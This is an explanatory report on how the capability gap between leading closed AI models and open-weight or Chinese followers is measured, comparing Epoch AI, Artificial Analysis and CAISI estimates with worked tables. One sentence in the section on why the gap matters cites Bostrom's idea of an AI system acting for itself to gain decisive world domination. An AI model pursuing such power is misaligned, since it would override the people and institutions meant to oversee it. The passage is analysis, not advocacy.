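# Measured capability gaps between leading AI developers and their followers

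## What it means for one AI system to be months behind another

A capability gap in artificial intelligence is how far one AI system trails the most capable one. Research groups, companies and governments measure such gaps by giving many models the same tests and comparing their scores and release dates, and they mostly report the results in months. In 2026 their estimates ranged from about two months to about ten. Part of that range reflects real disagreement about how good the trailing models are, but much of it arises because people use "the gap" to mean different measurements.

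The gap matters to policymakers because it allows time to examine a capability while only a few companies control the systems that have it. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that tracks AI progress, described the gap this way in a 2024 report, according to TIME.

### Leaders and followers in December 2026

The American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) have the strongest released models. Meta (Muse Spark) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) trail them. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Two days later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), ranked it first among American open-weight models, which anyone can download.

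The *frontier* is the best score any model had reached by a given date, and a *follower* is any developer or model behind it. Outsiders can usually test only what companies release, so most measurements use the *public frontier*, which excludes unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Ergo is an *open-weight model*, which means its developer has published its weights. A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone with enough hardware can use published weights to run the model. Amazon (2026) advertises that customers can keep Ergo on their own machines and adapt it with their own data. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and outsiders send requests to its service, so the developer can set terms, refuse some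 uses, or withdraw the model.

A developer that publishes weights gives up most of that control. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but TIME pointed out that such terms are hard to enforce once someone has downloaded the model. It cited a Reuters report that Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old Llama model. Publishing weights alone also doesn't make a model open source under the 2024 definition from the Open Source Initiative, the body that has traditionally set that standard. The definition also requires the training data and code. Meta published neither, and disputed the definition.

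The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed models are mostly American, but there are notable exceptions. Epoch AI's model data lists Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, as available only as a service. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched the much stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Meta, for years the best-known publisher of weights, released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. So a figure for open-weight models can differ from a figure for Chinese models even when the same people calculate both.

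### One number from many tests

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Any single benchmark is a poor measure of the gap between two systems. In the comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, where models work through scientific tasks, Kimi scored 35.7 and Claude scored 70.2. Someone who looked only at DeepSWE would conclude that the follower had caught up, even though it got about half the leader's score on the science test.

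A second difficulty, Epoch AI explains, is that a benchmark can separate models only while their scores fall between the two ends of the scale. A bad model and a worse one both score 0% on a hard test, and a very good model and an even better one both score 100%. Models improve so quickly that they do not stay in the middle range for long, so a test that was useful in 2023 is of little use in 2026.

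A *capability index* is meant to avoid both problems. It is a single number for a model's ability, fitted statistically to its results on many benchmarks. Suppose some old models took tests A and B, some new models took tests B and C, and no model took all three. The old models' results show how much harder B is than A, and the new models' results show how much harder C is than B, so the index can place all the models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this method, which needs no assumption about how fast models improve over time or with more computing power.

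The best-known result is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's overall ability to its expected score. The curve is near zero for weak models, rises through the middle, and flattens near the top. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from overlapping results rather than setting it by hand, and a model needs at least four benchmark results to get a general score. Artificial Analysis builds its Progress Index in a similar way, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Raschka's figures are based on that index.

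ECI scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another, because Epoch AI defined the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5. When the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If that conversion holds, a follower that stays 5 points behind the leader has about half the leader's time horizon, whether the leader's is two hours or two days.

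Indexes have the same faults as the tests they combine. A developer can train its models towards well-known benchmarks, which raises their scores more than their ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, and if so, the published gaps are too small. An index can also give a low overall score to a model that is superb at one thing.

### Points and months

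The *score gap* is the difference in points between the frontier and a follower on the same day. The *lag* is the time between the frontier reaching a score and a follower matching it.

A follower's lag in months and its gap in score can change independently. If two people walk up the same hill path ten minutes apart, the one in front is only slightly higher on the gentle lower slope. Where the path steepens, the difference in elevation grows, although they are still ten minutes apart. When the frontier's score rises at a steady rate, the score gap equals the lag in months multiplied by the number of points the frontier gains per month.

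A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in capability grows. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 is at about 126 and its GPT-4o of May 2024 at about 129, so the frontier rose 3 points in fourteen months. Over the next fifteen months it rose 21 points, to GPT-5. A follower exactly four months behind throughout would have trailed by less than one point at the first pace and by almost six at the second. On the conversion to task length, it would have gone from near-parity to handling tasks less than half as long as the leader's. Conversely, if the frontier speeds up and the score gap holds steady, the lag in months shrinks even though followers are no closer in score.

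A lag also grows between releases. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. It was 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Some published figures give the lag on release day, some the current lag, and some an average over months. The average will usually be higher than the release-day figure because it includes the time between releases.

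The lag also depends on whether one looks backward or forward in time. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the frontier was at the best follower's current level. One can calculate it now because both scores already exist. The *forward-looking lag* is how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. This is usually what people want to know, but nobody can know it until followers reach that level.

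The gap also depends on which follower is being compared. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The best open-weight models, which generally need far more hardware, catch up sooner.

### Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days or sixteen months

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the strongest open-weight model, on 23 July 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the closed models. Epoch AI's 2024 report put open models about one year behind, and TIME's account of the report gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about sixteen months to match the first version of GPT-4. Both figures describe a past gap, but they show that careful estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of about seven.

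Raschka started from Llama's score and looked back to the first day a closed model had reached it. That was 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, 71 days before 23 July. Epoch AI started from GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, and looked forward to an open model that matched it a little over sixteen months later. Raschka's figure is the backward-looking lag as of July 2024, while Epoch AI's is the forward-looking lag as of March 2023, which was known by late 2024.

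Scores from Epoch AI's later index help to show why both can be right:

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Time until Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.96 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 126.97 | 4½ months |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | 127.64 | 3½ months |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 128.91 | 71 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.00 | not reached |
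| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 129.05 | |

Llama passed four closed models on the same day. Which lag one reports depends on which of the four one picks, and because the frontier had moved so little since GPT-4, a difference of 3 points covers more than a year. (The uncertainty on each of these scores is several points, so the order of neighbours in the table is not secure. That the index and Raschka's different one both match Llama with GPT-4o is some reassurance.)

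When Llama was released that July, the frontier model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about one point higher. Open-weight models had passed Claude's score by December 2024 at the latest, when Microsoft released Phi-4 with a score of 131.15. The backward-looking lag on the day of Llama's release was 71 days. The forward-looking lag, which is a separate measure and not a correction of the first, turned out to be at most 142 days.

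The date when open models reached GPT-4 depends on which version of GPT-4 is meant. OpenAI revised GPT-4 in June 2023, and the revised version scores about 4 points lower than the original on Epoch AI's index. Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B had already passed the revised version in April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4 first appeared. Llama 3 70B also scored higher than the June version on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 38% to 33% in Epoch AI's measurements, though the margins of error are about as wide as the difference.

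The choice of yardstick can matter as much as the choice of question. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024:

- On the Epoch index, the first closed model to have reached V3's score was OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024, three and a half months before.
- The newsletter SemiAnalysis, which averaged four scores with equal weight, matched V3 with GPT-4o, seven and a half months before.
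- The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, matched it with Claude 3 Opus, almost ten months before.

These estimates all measure back from the same model on the same date, yet they differ nearly threefold. A small change in a follower's score can match the follower with a much older or newer leading model, which is a reason to distrust differences of a month or two between published lags.

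### Why the size of the gap matters

These gaps matter partly because a lead in AI could bring power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let a company, a state or an AI system acting for itself achieve complete world domination. A company could top every benchmark for years without coming close to such an advantage.

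In a *multipolar field*, several developers or states have AI of comparable power and none can dominate the rest. Some can be ahead of others, as long as the followers are too capable for the leader to override.

The length of a lag in months does not by itself show how important the lag is. According to Bostrom, that depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days, a follower three months behind may arrive too late to matter, but if it takes decades, three months is very little.

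## Overall capability: the gap measured by Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the indexes of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, several flagship open-weight models have trailed by two to six months. The two sources often give incompatible figures for the same model, even though their overall figures look compatible. One model released in April 2026 was two months behind on one index and more than eight on the other.

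### How Epoch AI turns scores into a lag

The ECI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, in which a model of ability C has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D. The parameter a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 0.5. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores it has collected.

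The resulting numbers are estimates, and some models have scores on only a few of the tests. Epoch AI uses the bootstrap to check how reliable the ranking is. It draws a new set of scores at random from its collection, with replacement, so some scores appear several times and others not at all. It then refits the index and repeats the process many times. The order of two models is fairly secure if it stays the same in nearly every refit, but if it changes often, the data cannot separate them.

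Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and published the average. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. That day's lag is the time since that date. Epoch AI counted a frontier model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits.

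This rule is generous to followers, because a model that wins in only 6% of refits still counts as having caught up. Noisier scores also produce more ties, which shorten the measured lag. Running more benchmarks on the same models would break some of these ties and probably increase the lag. Epoch AI also gives the result under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to score higher than the closed model. The average lag then rises from four months to six.

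### The results of October 2025 and May 2026

Epoch AI published its first estimate of the gap on this index in October 2025. The estimate was three months in the headline and 3.5 months in the method note (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The method note also includes a score gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

Those averages cover January 2023 to October 2025, and the gap varied widely in that time. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about fourteen months, with Epoch AI counting their scores of 125 and 126 as a tie. A few months later the gap had closed. By the same tolerance, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Raschka's figure of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B comes from a method without this tolerance.

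The second estimate, by Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, puts the gap in early 2026 at four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The evidence is thin for the slight widening described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the two averages were calculated differently. In October Epoch AI averaged over score levels, giving every point on the scale the same weight, while in May it averaged over days. One average also spans nearly three years and the other five months. Both results fit a steady lag of several months at least as well as a growing one.

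Epoch AI thinks its May figure could be too low, because some developers train towards public benchmarks and closed developers hold some models back.

Within those five months, the score gap widened and narrowed as new models were released. The gap on Epoch AI's scores was 6.0 points on 27 January, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. It had grown to 9.5 by 5 March, after several closed releases ending with GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 narrowed it to 6.1 on 20 April, and GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to almost 8 three days later.

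### One model worked through: Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6 shows what goes into such an average. Epoch AI gave it 151.60 in May 2026. These are the closed models that matter for the comparison, with the scores from May and the re-estimated ones from September:

| Model | Release | Days before Kimi K2.6 | ECI, May | ECI, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 256 | 150.00 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 195 | 150.21 | 150.29 |
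| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153 | 153.45 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 130 | 154.19 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 74 | 155.89 | 156.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 46 | 157.73 | 158.55 |
| **Kimi K2.6 (open)** | 20 April 2026 | | 151.60 | 151.00 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | | 159.35 | 161.71 |

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released 153 days before Kimi K2.6, was the first closed model with an ECI score at or above Kimi's. Of the earlier closed models with scores, GPT-5 Pro came closest, but it was more than a point short. Two closed systems from the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, are in Epoch AI's data but have no score. If either would have scored above 151.6, Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind.

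In the May data, Kimi's score has an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Taken at face value, and assuming the closed models' scores are exact, that interval is consistent with any lag from zero to more than eight months. At the bottom of the interval, the first closed model ahead of Kimi is GPT-5, and the lag is 256 days. At the top, no closed model had reached Kimi's level by 20 April, so Kimi would have been the frontier for three days.

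That exaggerates the doubt, because a refit that raises Kimi's score tends to raise Gemini 3 Pro's as well, so the difference between them is steadier than either score alone. This is why Epoch AI compares models within the same refit. In May, GPT-5 had an interval of 11 points, although the scale sets its score at 150 by definition. In the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-5 has no interval, and Kimi K2.6's runs only from 149.4 to 152.6. With those scores, the lag is 153 days at the centre and top of the interval, and 256 days at the bottom.

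The estimated lag jumps from 153 days to 256, with no values in between, because the best score rose by only about a quarter of a point in the 103 days between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. A follower that scores 150.0 is matched to the August model and counted as about eight months behind, while one that scores 150.3 is matched to the November model and counted as about five months behind. The score difference between those two estimates is far smaller than the measurement error.

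Epoch AI's tolerance for ties, by contrast, shortens the lag. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, its lag starts only when GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead, and is 130 days. If it also counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag is 74 days.

### Why 8 points can mean four months or eight

Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 259 days (about eight and a half months) apart. Yet the average lag associated with the same 8 points is four months. Neither figure is an arithmetical mistake, but the gap in points can't be directly converted into the lag in months.

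Two of the missing months come from the ties. Without them Epoch AI's average is six months.

Much of the rest comes from the autumn of 2025, when the frontier barely moved. GPT-5 came out in August and was still within a fraction of a point of the best available model in mid-November. Gemini 3 Pro then advanced the frontier, and GPT-5.5 followed 156 days later. On 23 April, Kimi K2.6 stood 7.75 points below the new GPT-5.5 Pro, and the frontier had passed Kimi's level 156 days earlier. A gap of nearly 8 points therefore corresponded to a lag of about five months. The comparison with GPT-5 adds the three months in which the leaders barely improved.

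A third conversion uses the frontier's average rate of increase, which smooths out the steps. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. The frontier for models without such reasoning had risen by 6 points a year, so 8 points would take sixteen months.

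Six months seems to be the best single estimate of the gap in early 2026, measured as the time since the frontier passed the level that open-weight models had then reached. The estimate falls to four months if we resolve most of the uncertainties in the followers' favor.

The points have a weakness of their own. Between May and September, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro went up by more than 2 points and its estimate for Kimi K2.6 went down by 0.6. The gap between the two grew from 7.75 points to 10.71, though the models were the same as before. Kimi's lag stayed at 153 days, because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model above it. A lag depends only on the order of the models, so it can survive a stretching of the scale that changes every score gap. (It is of course vulnerable to a change in the order, which on a flat stretch takes very little.)

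A single release can also change the measured gap more than all of these choices. On 15 July 2026 the best open-weight model in the September data was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 10.5 points less than Claude Fable 5, the frontier model, and was 239 days behind. The next day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and by Epoch AI's dates and scores, the gap fell to 5.2 points and the lag to 133 days. That overnight drop of more than three months is far larger than the difference between Epoch AI's October and May averages.

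### The same models on Artificial Analysis's indexes

The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* follows the open-weight models that beat every earlier one on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. By 17 June 2026, 23 of the 324 open models it covers had done so. The lag it measures peaks at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, then falls to between 2 and 3.5 months for the latest releases. On this measure alone, open-weight developers appear to have nearly closed the gap.

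The ECI gives a different history. The table sets the tracker's lags, and for Kimi K3 a figure from Raschka, beside lags worked out from Epoch AI's September scores in the strict way, with no allowance for ties:

| Open-weight model | Release | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
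| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.1 months | 4.4 months |

From DeepSeek V3 to V4 Pro, the lag falls by more than seven months on the Intelligence Index but rises by five on the ECI. Measurement error in V4 Pro's ECI score cannot account for this difference. The score, 149.2, is on the flat stretch just below GPT-5, where a small change in score can change the 8.5-month lag substantially. But even the top of the score's interval, 151.2, gives a lag of about five months, more than twice the tracker's figure. The indexes also differ on which open-weight model was the best at the time. V4 Pro set a new record on the Intelligence Index but scored lower on the ECI than Kimi K2.6, which had come out four days earlier.

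For DeepSeek V3, the more likely cause is the tracker's method of measurement. It scores every model back to 2023 on the current version of the Intelligence Index, whose tests are hard enough for the models of 2026. Old models score close together near the bottom, where their order is noisy, according to the tracker's own notes. The tracker matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which scores more than 6 points lower than V3 on the ECI.

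The explanation is less clear for the newer models. The indexes contain different tests, and followers have caught up faster on some than on others, so an index with more of the tests followers do well on will show a shorter lag. Both organisations have defensible reasons for their choice of tests, so I see no way to tell which lag is correct.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo in December 2026

Raschka preferred the Progress Index to the Intelligence Index because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the Intelligence Index between versions. By his figures, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at launch, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. He makes no allowance for ties, so his figures are comparable to Epoch AI's six-month figure, not its four-month one.

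When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, it was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and its lag was 64 days. The lag grows by one day each day until a follower releases a better model, and then it drops. Kimi's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December and will reach 121 by 31 December if no better open-weight model appears by then. From 4 November to 3 December, its average lag was about 78 days, two weeks more than at launch.

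New closed models do not change this kind of lag. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, while Kimi had 337. If Fable 5.2 had scored 500, Kimi would still have been 93 days behind, because Fable 5.1 would still have been the first closed model to reach Kimi's level. The higher score would have increased only the score gap and, later, the time open-weight developers need to reach Fable 5.2.

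The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier, on 9 June. So the leading Chinese and American open-weight models were almost three months apart, and the 93-day lag describes one company's model more than open-weight models in general.

### The trend line that reached zero

About six months before Raschka's comparison, a forecast predicted that the gap would close on the date of that comparison. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) started from a chart circulating on Twitter that showed the lag on the Intelligence Index shrinking steadily from about the summer of 2024. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag and extended it. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

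He then argued against his own forecast. Artificial Analysis also publishes results on 18 individual benchmarks, and he repeated the calculation for each. The average lag across all 18 stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. Most of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

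Even the flat average may flatter the open-weight side. Dborin measured the open frontier on each benchmark separately, so the best open model in mathematics need not be the best one in coding. Someone who downloads a single model gets only that model's strengths. (The closed frontier is a composite in the same way, so the net effect is hard to work out.)

On 3 December itself, Raschka found a lag of 93 days. He used the Progress Index, while the trend line was based on the Intelligence Index, so this is not an exact test of the forecast. But a lag of zero requires an open-weight model that equals the best closed one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points short. Three months is also within the range that the Intelligence Index already showed in June.

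The choice of index has little to do with why a straight line was a poor guide here. On the tracker's figures, the lag fell by roughly a third of a month per month between DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5.2. To keep that up, followers must cover about four months of the leaders' past progress every three months. That is conceivable while they are retracing steps others have already taken, but fewer such steps remain close to the frontier. Extending the line another few months would also take the lag below zero, putting open-weight models ahead of every closed model on the market.

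## DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US government's estimate of eight months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. It lagged by about two months on the Intelligence Index and more than eight on the ECI. A week after the release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best released American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months.

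### Nine benchmarks and a token budget

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine are not public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on their questions. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, though a few outside parties may have seen that part. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

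On PortBench and two other benchmarks, the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools before it finishes. CAISI gave every model the same agent software. Because an agent can go on almost indefinitely, CAISI also gave every model the same budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software projects.

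The weights roughly reflect that writing tokens costs more than reading them. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each token it reads for the first time counts as 23% of a token, and every read, including the first, adds 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million different ones, or 10 million counting repeats, uses 200,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 630,000 weighted tokens. That is within the budget for PortBench but over the budget for SWE-Bench Verified.

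### What a gap of 460 points means

To get one number per model, CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

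CAISI left out Epoch AI's extra parameter a, so in its statistical model every task is equally good at telling AI models apart. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts well.

In this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI converts θ to points on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

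OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of 28. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and those of GPT-5.5 are about 14 to 1, which is a success rate of 93%. The same 460 points look very different on easier and harder tasks:

| V4 Pro's success rate | Predicted rate for GPT-5.5 | Difference in percentage points |
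|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99.2% | 9 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

These predictions are for single tasks. The ratio of odds on a whole benchmark is usually smaller, because the average includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can. On the hacking challenges, for example, the overall scores give a ratio of about five.

### Where V4 Pro fell behind

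Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a useful third model to compare:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
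| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| **Overall points** | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On the other six benchmarks, it was never more than 7 points behind. It beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and came within a point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA. On those six results alone, V4 Pro could reasonably have been called the equal of Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old.

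DeepSeek's technical report led to much the same conclusion. On the tests DeepSeek chose, according to CAISI, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated gap by about six months. DeepSeek left out the three tests with the wide gaps, but it was not necessarily hiding anything, since it had no access to PortBench.

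Secrecy can't be the whole explanation for the three wide gaps, even though private questions are harder to train towards. The hacking benchmark is public, and V4 Pro did worst there. (Its 32% is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used the fitted model to fill in the rest.)

### Eight months in April, six in June

The estimate of eight months comes from matching V4 Pro with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 260 days earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's record-setting models and described the overall American lead as roughly eight months.

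That second statement depends on which Chinese models CAISI had tested. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable of those, so a model it had not tested could have been better. Epoch AI's scores put one such model, Kimi K2.6, only about five months behind.

CAISI did not estimate a lag in months in its 2025 evaluations. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the DeepSeek models on almost every benchmark, and its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. In December, CAISI (2025) published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3% and the best American model 90.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 73.5%. The gap was much larger in hacking than in general knowledge,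 and V4 Pro showed the same pattern five months later.

GPT-5 did better than Kimi K2 Thinking on seven of the eight tests, and it was already three months old when Kimi came out. So Kimi was probably more than three months behind, but the results don't show how much more.

I don't think the evaluations together show a widening gap. Four benchmarks appear in both the Kimi and the V4 Pro results. From the Kimi evaluation to the V4 Pro one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model tested shrank on SWE-Bench Verified (from about 10 points to 7) and OTIS-AIME (from 8 to 3). It grew on GPQA (from 3 to 5), and on SMT, Kimi had been a point ahead while V4 Pro was 3 behind. Most of these scores are near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a large gap.

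The trend lines do not show whether the gap is widening either. If it were, the American and Chinese lines would spread apart, but CAISI publishes neither their slopes nor a test of whether the slopes differ. Its wording, that the lead "tends" to be eight months, suggests a steady gap.

The next general evaluation implied a shorter lag of about six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) matched that model with GPT-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 187 days after the release of GPT-5.2.

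This is weak evidence that the gap was closing. GLM-5.2 did little better than V4 Pro on most of the tests they shared:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 39.3% |
| PortBench | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| FrontierScience | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4% | 91.4% |

The American model that GLM-5.2 matched was four months newer than the one V4 Pro matched. The tests had also changed. The July fit used 15 benchmarks and no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst. If GLM-5.2 was also weak at abstract reasoning, dropping that test shortened its measured lag. However, GLM-5.2's lag was also shorter than V4 Pro's on the ECI, though it was longer on the Intelligence Index.

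The lag in a particular field can also be shorter than the overall lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China rejected the assumption that Chinese models remain safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

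GLM-5.2 is the latest model for which the centre has published a general evaluation. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also from July, and the centre's September assessment of GLM-5.3 cover only hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites the September assessment alongside the team's own tests at Anthropic. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the models that reduced the lag on other indexes, therefore have no official general estimate.

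### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders can't check PortBench for faulty tasks or for features that happen to suit American models. In May, CAISI promised a fuller description, but the July report adds only a few lines. Outsiders can't check ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks either, although an independent foundation wrote those. Publishing the tasks would let developers train on them.

CAISI checked that it was running V4 Pro properly. It ran the published weights on its own rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and it reproduced the GPQA score that DeepSeek reported. A badly configured model would probably not have matched that score. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so the match is weak evidence that CAISI's agent software got V4 Pro's best performance on long tasks.

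CAISI's impartiality is also open to question, because it belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American companies, and it was assessing their Chinese competitors. When CAISI published the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists US dominance of international standards among its aims.

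The best reply to the charge of bias is that CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly, though it could still have chosen a set that it expected to favour American models. It has also published results unfavourable to American companies. Although it found in 2025 that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. And when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

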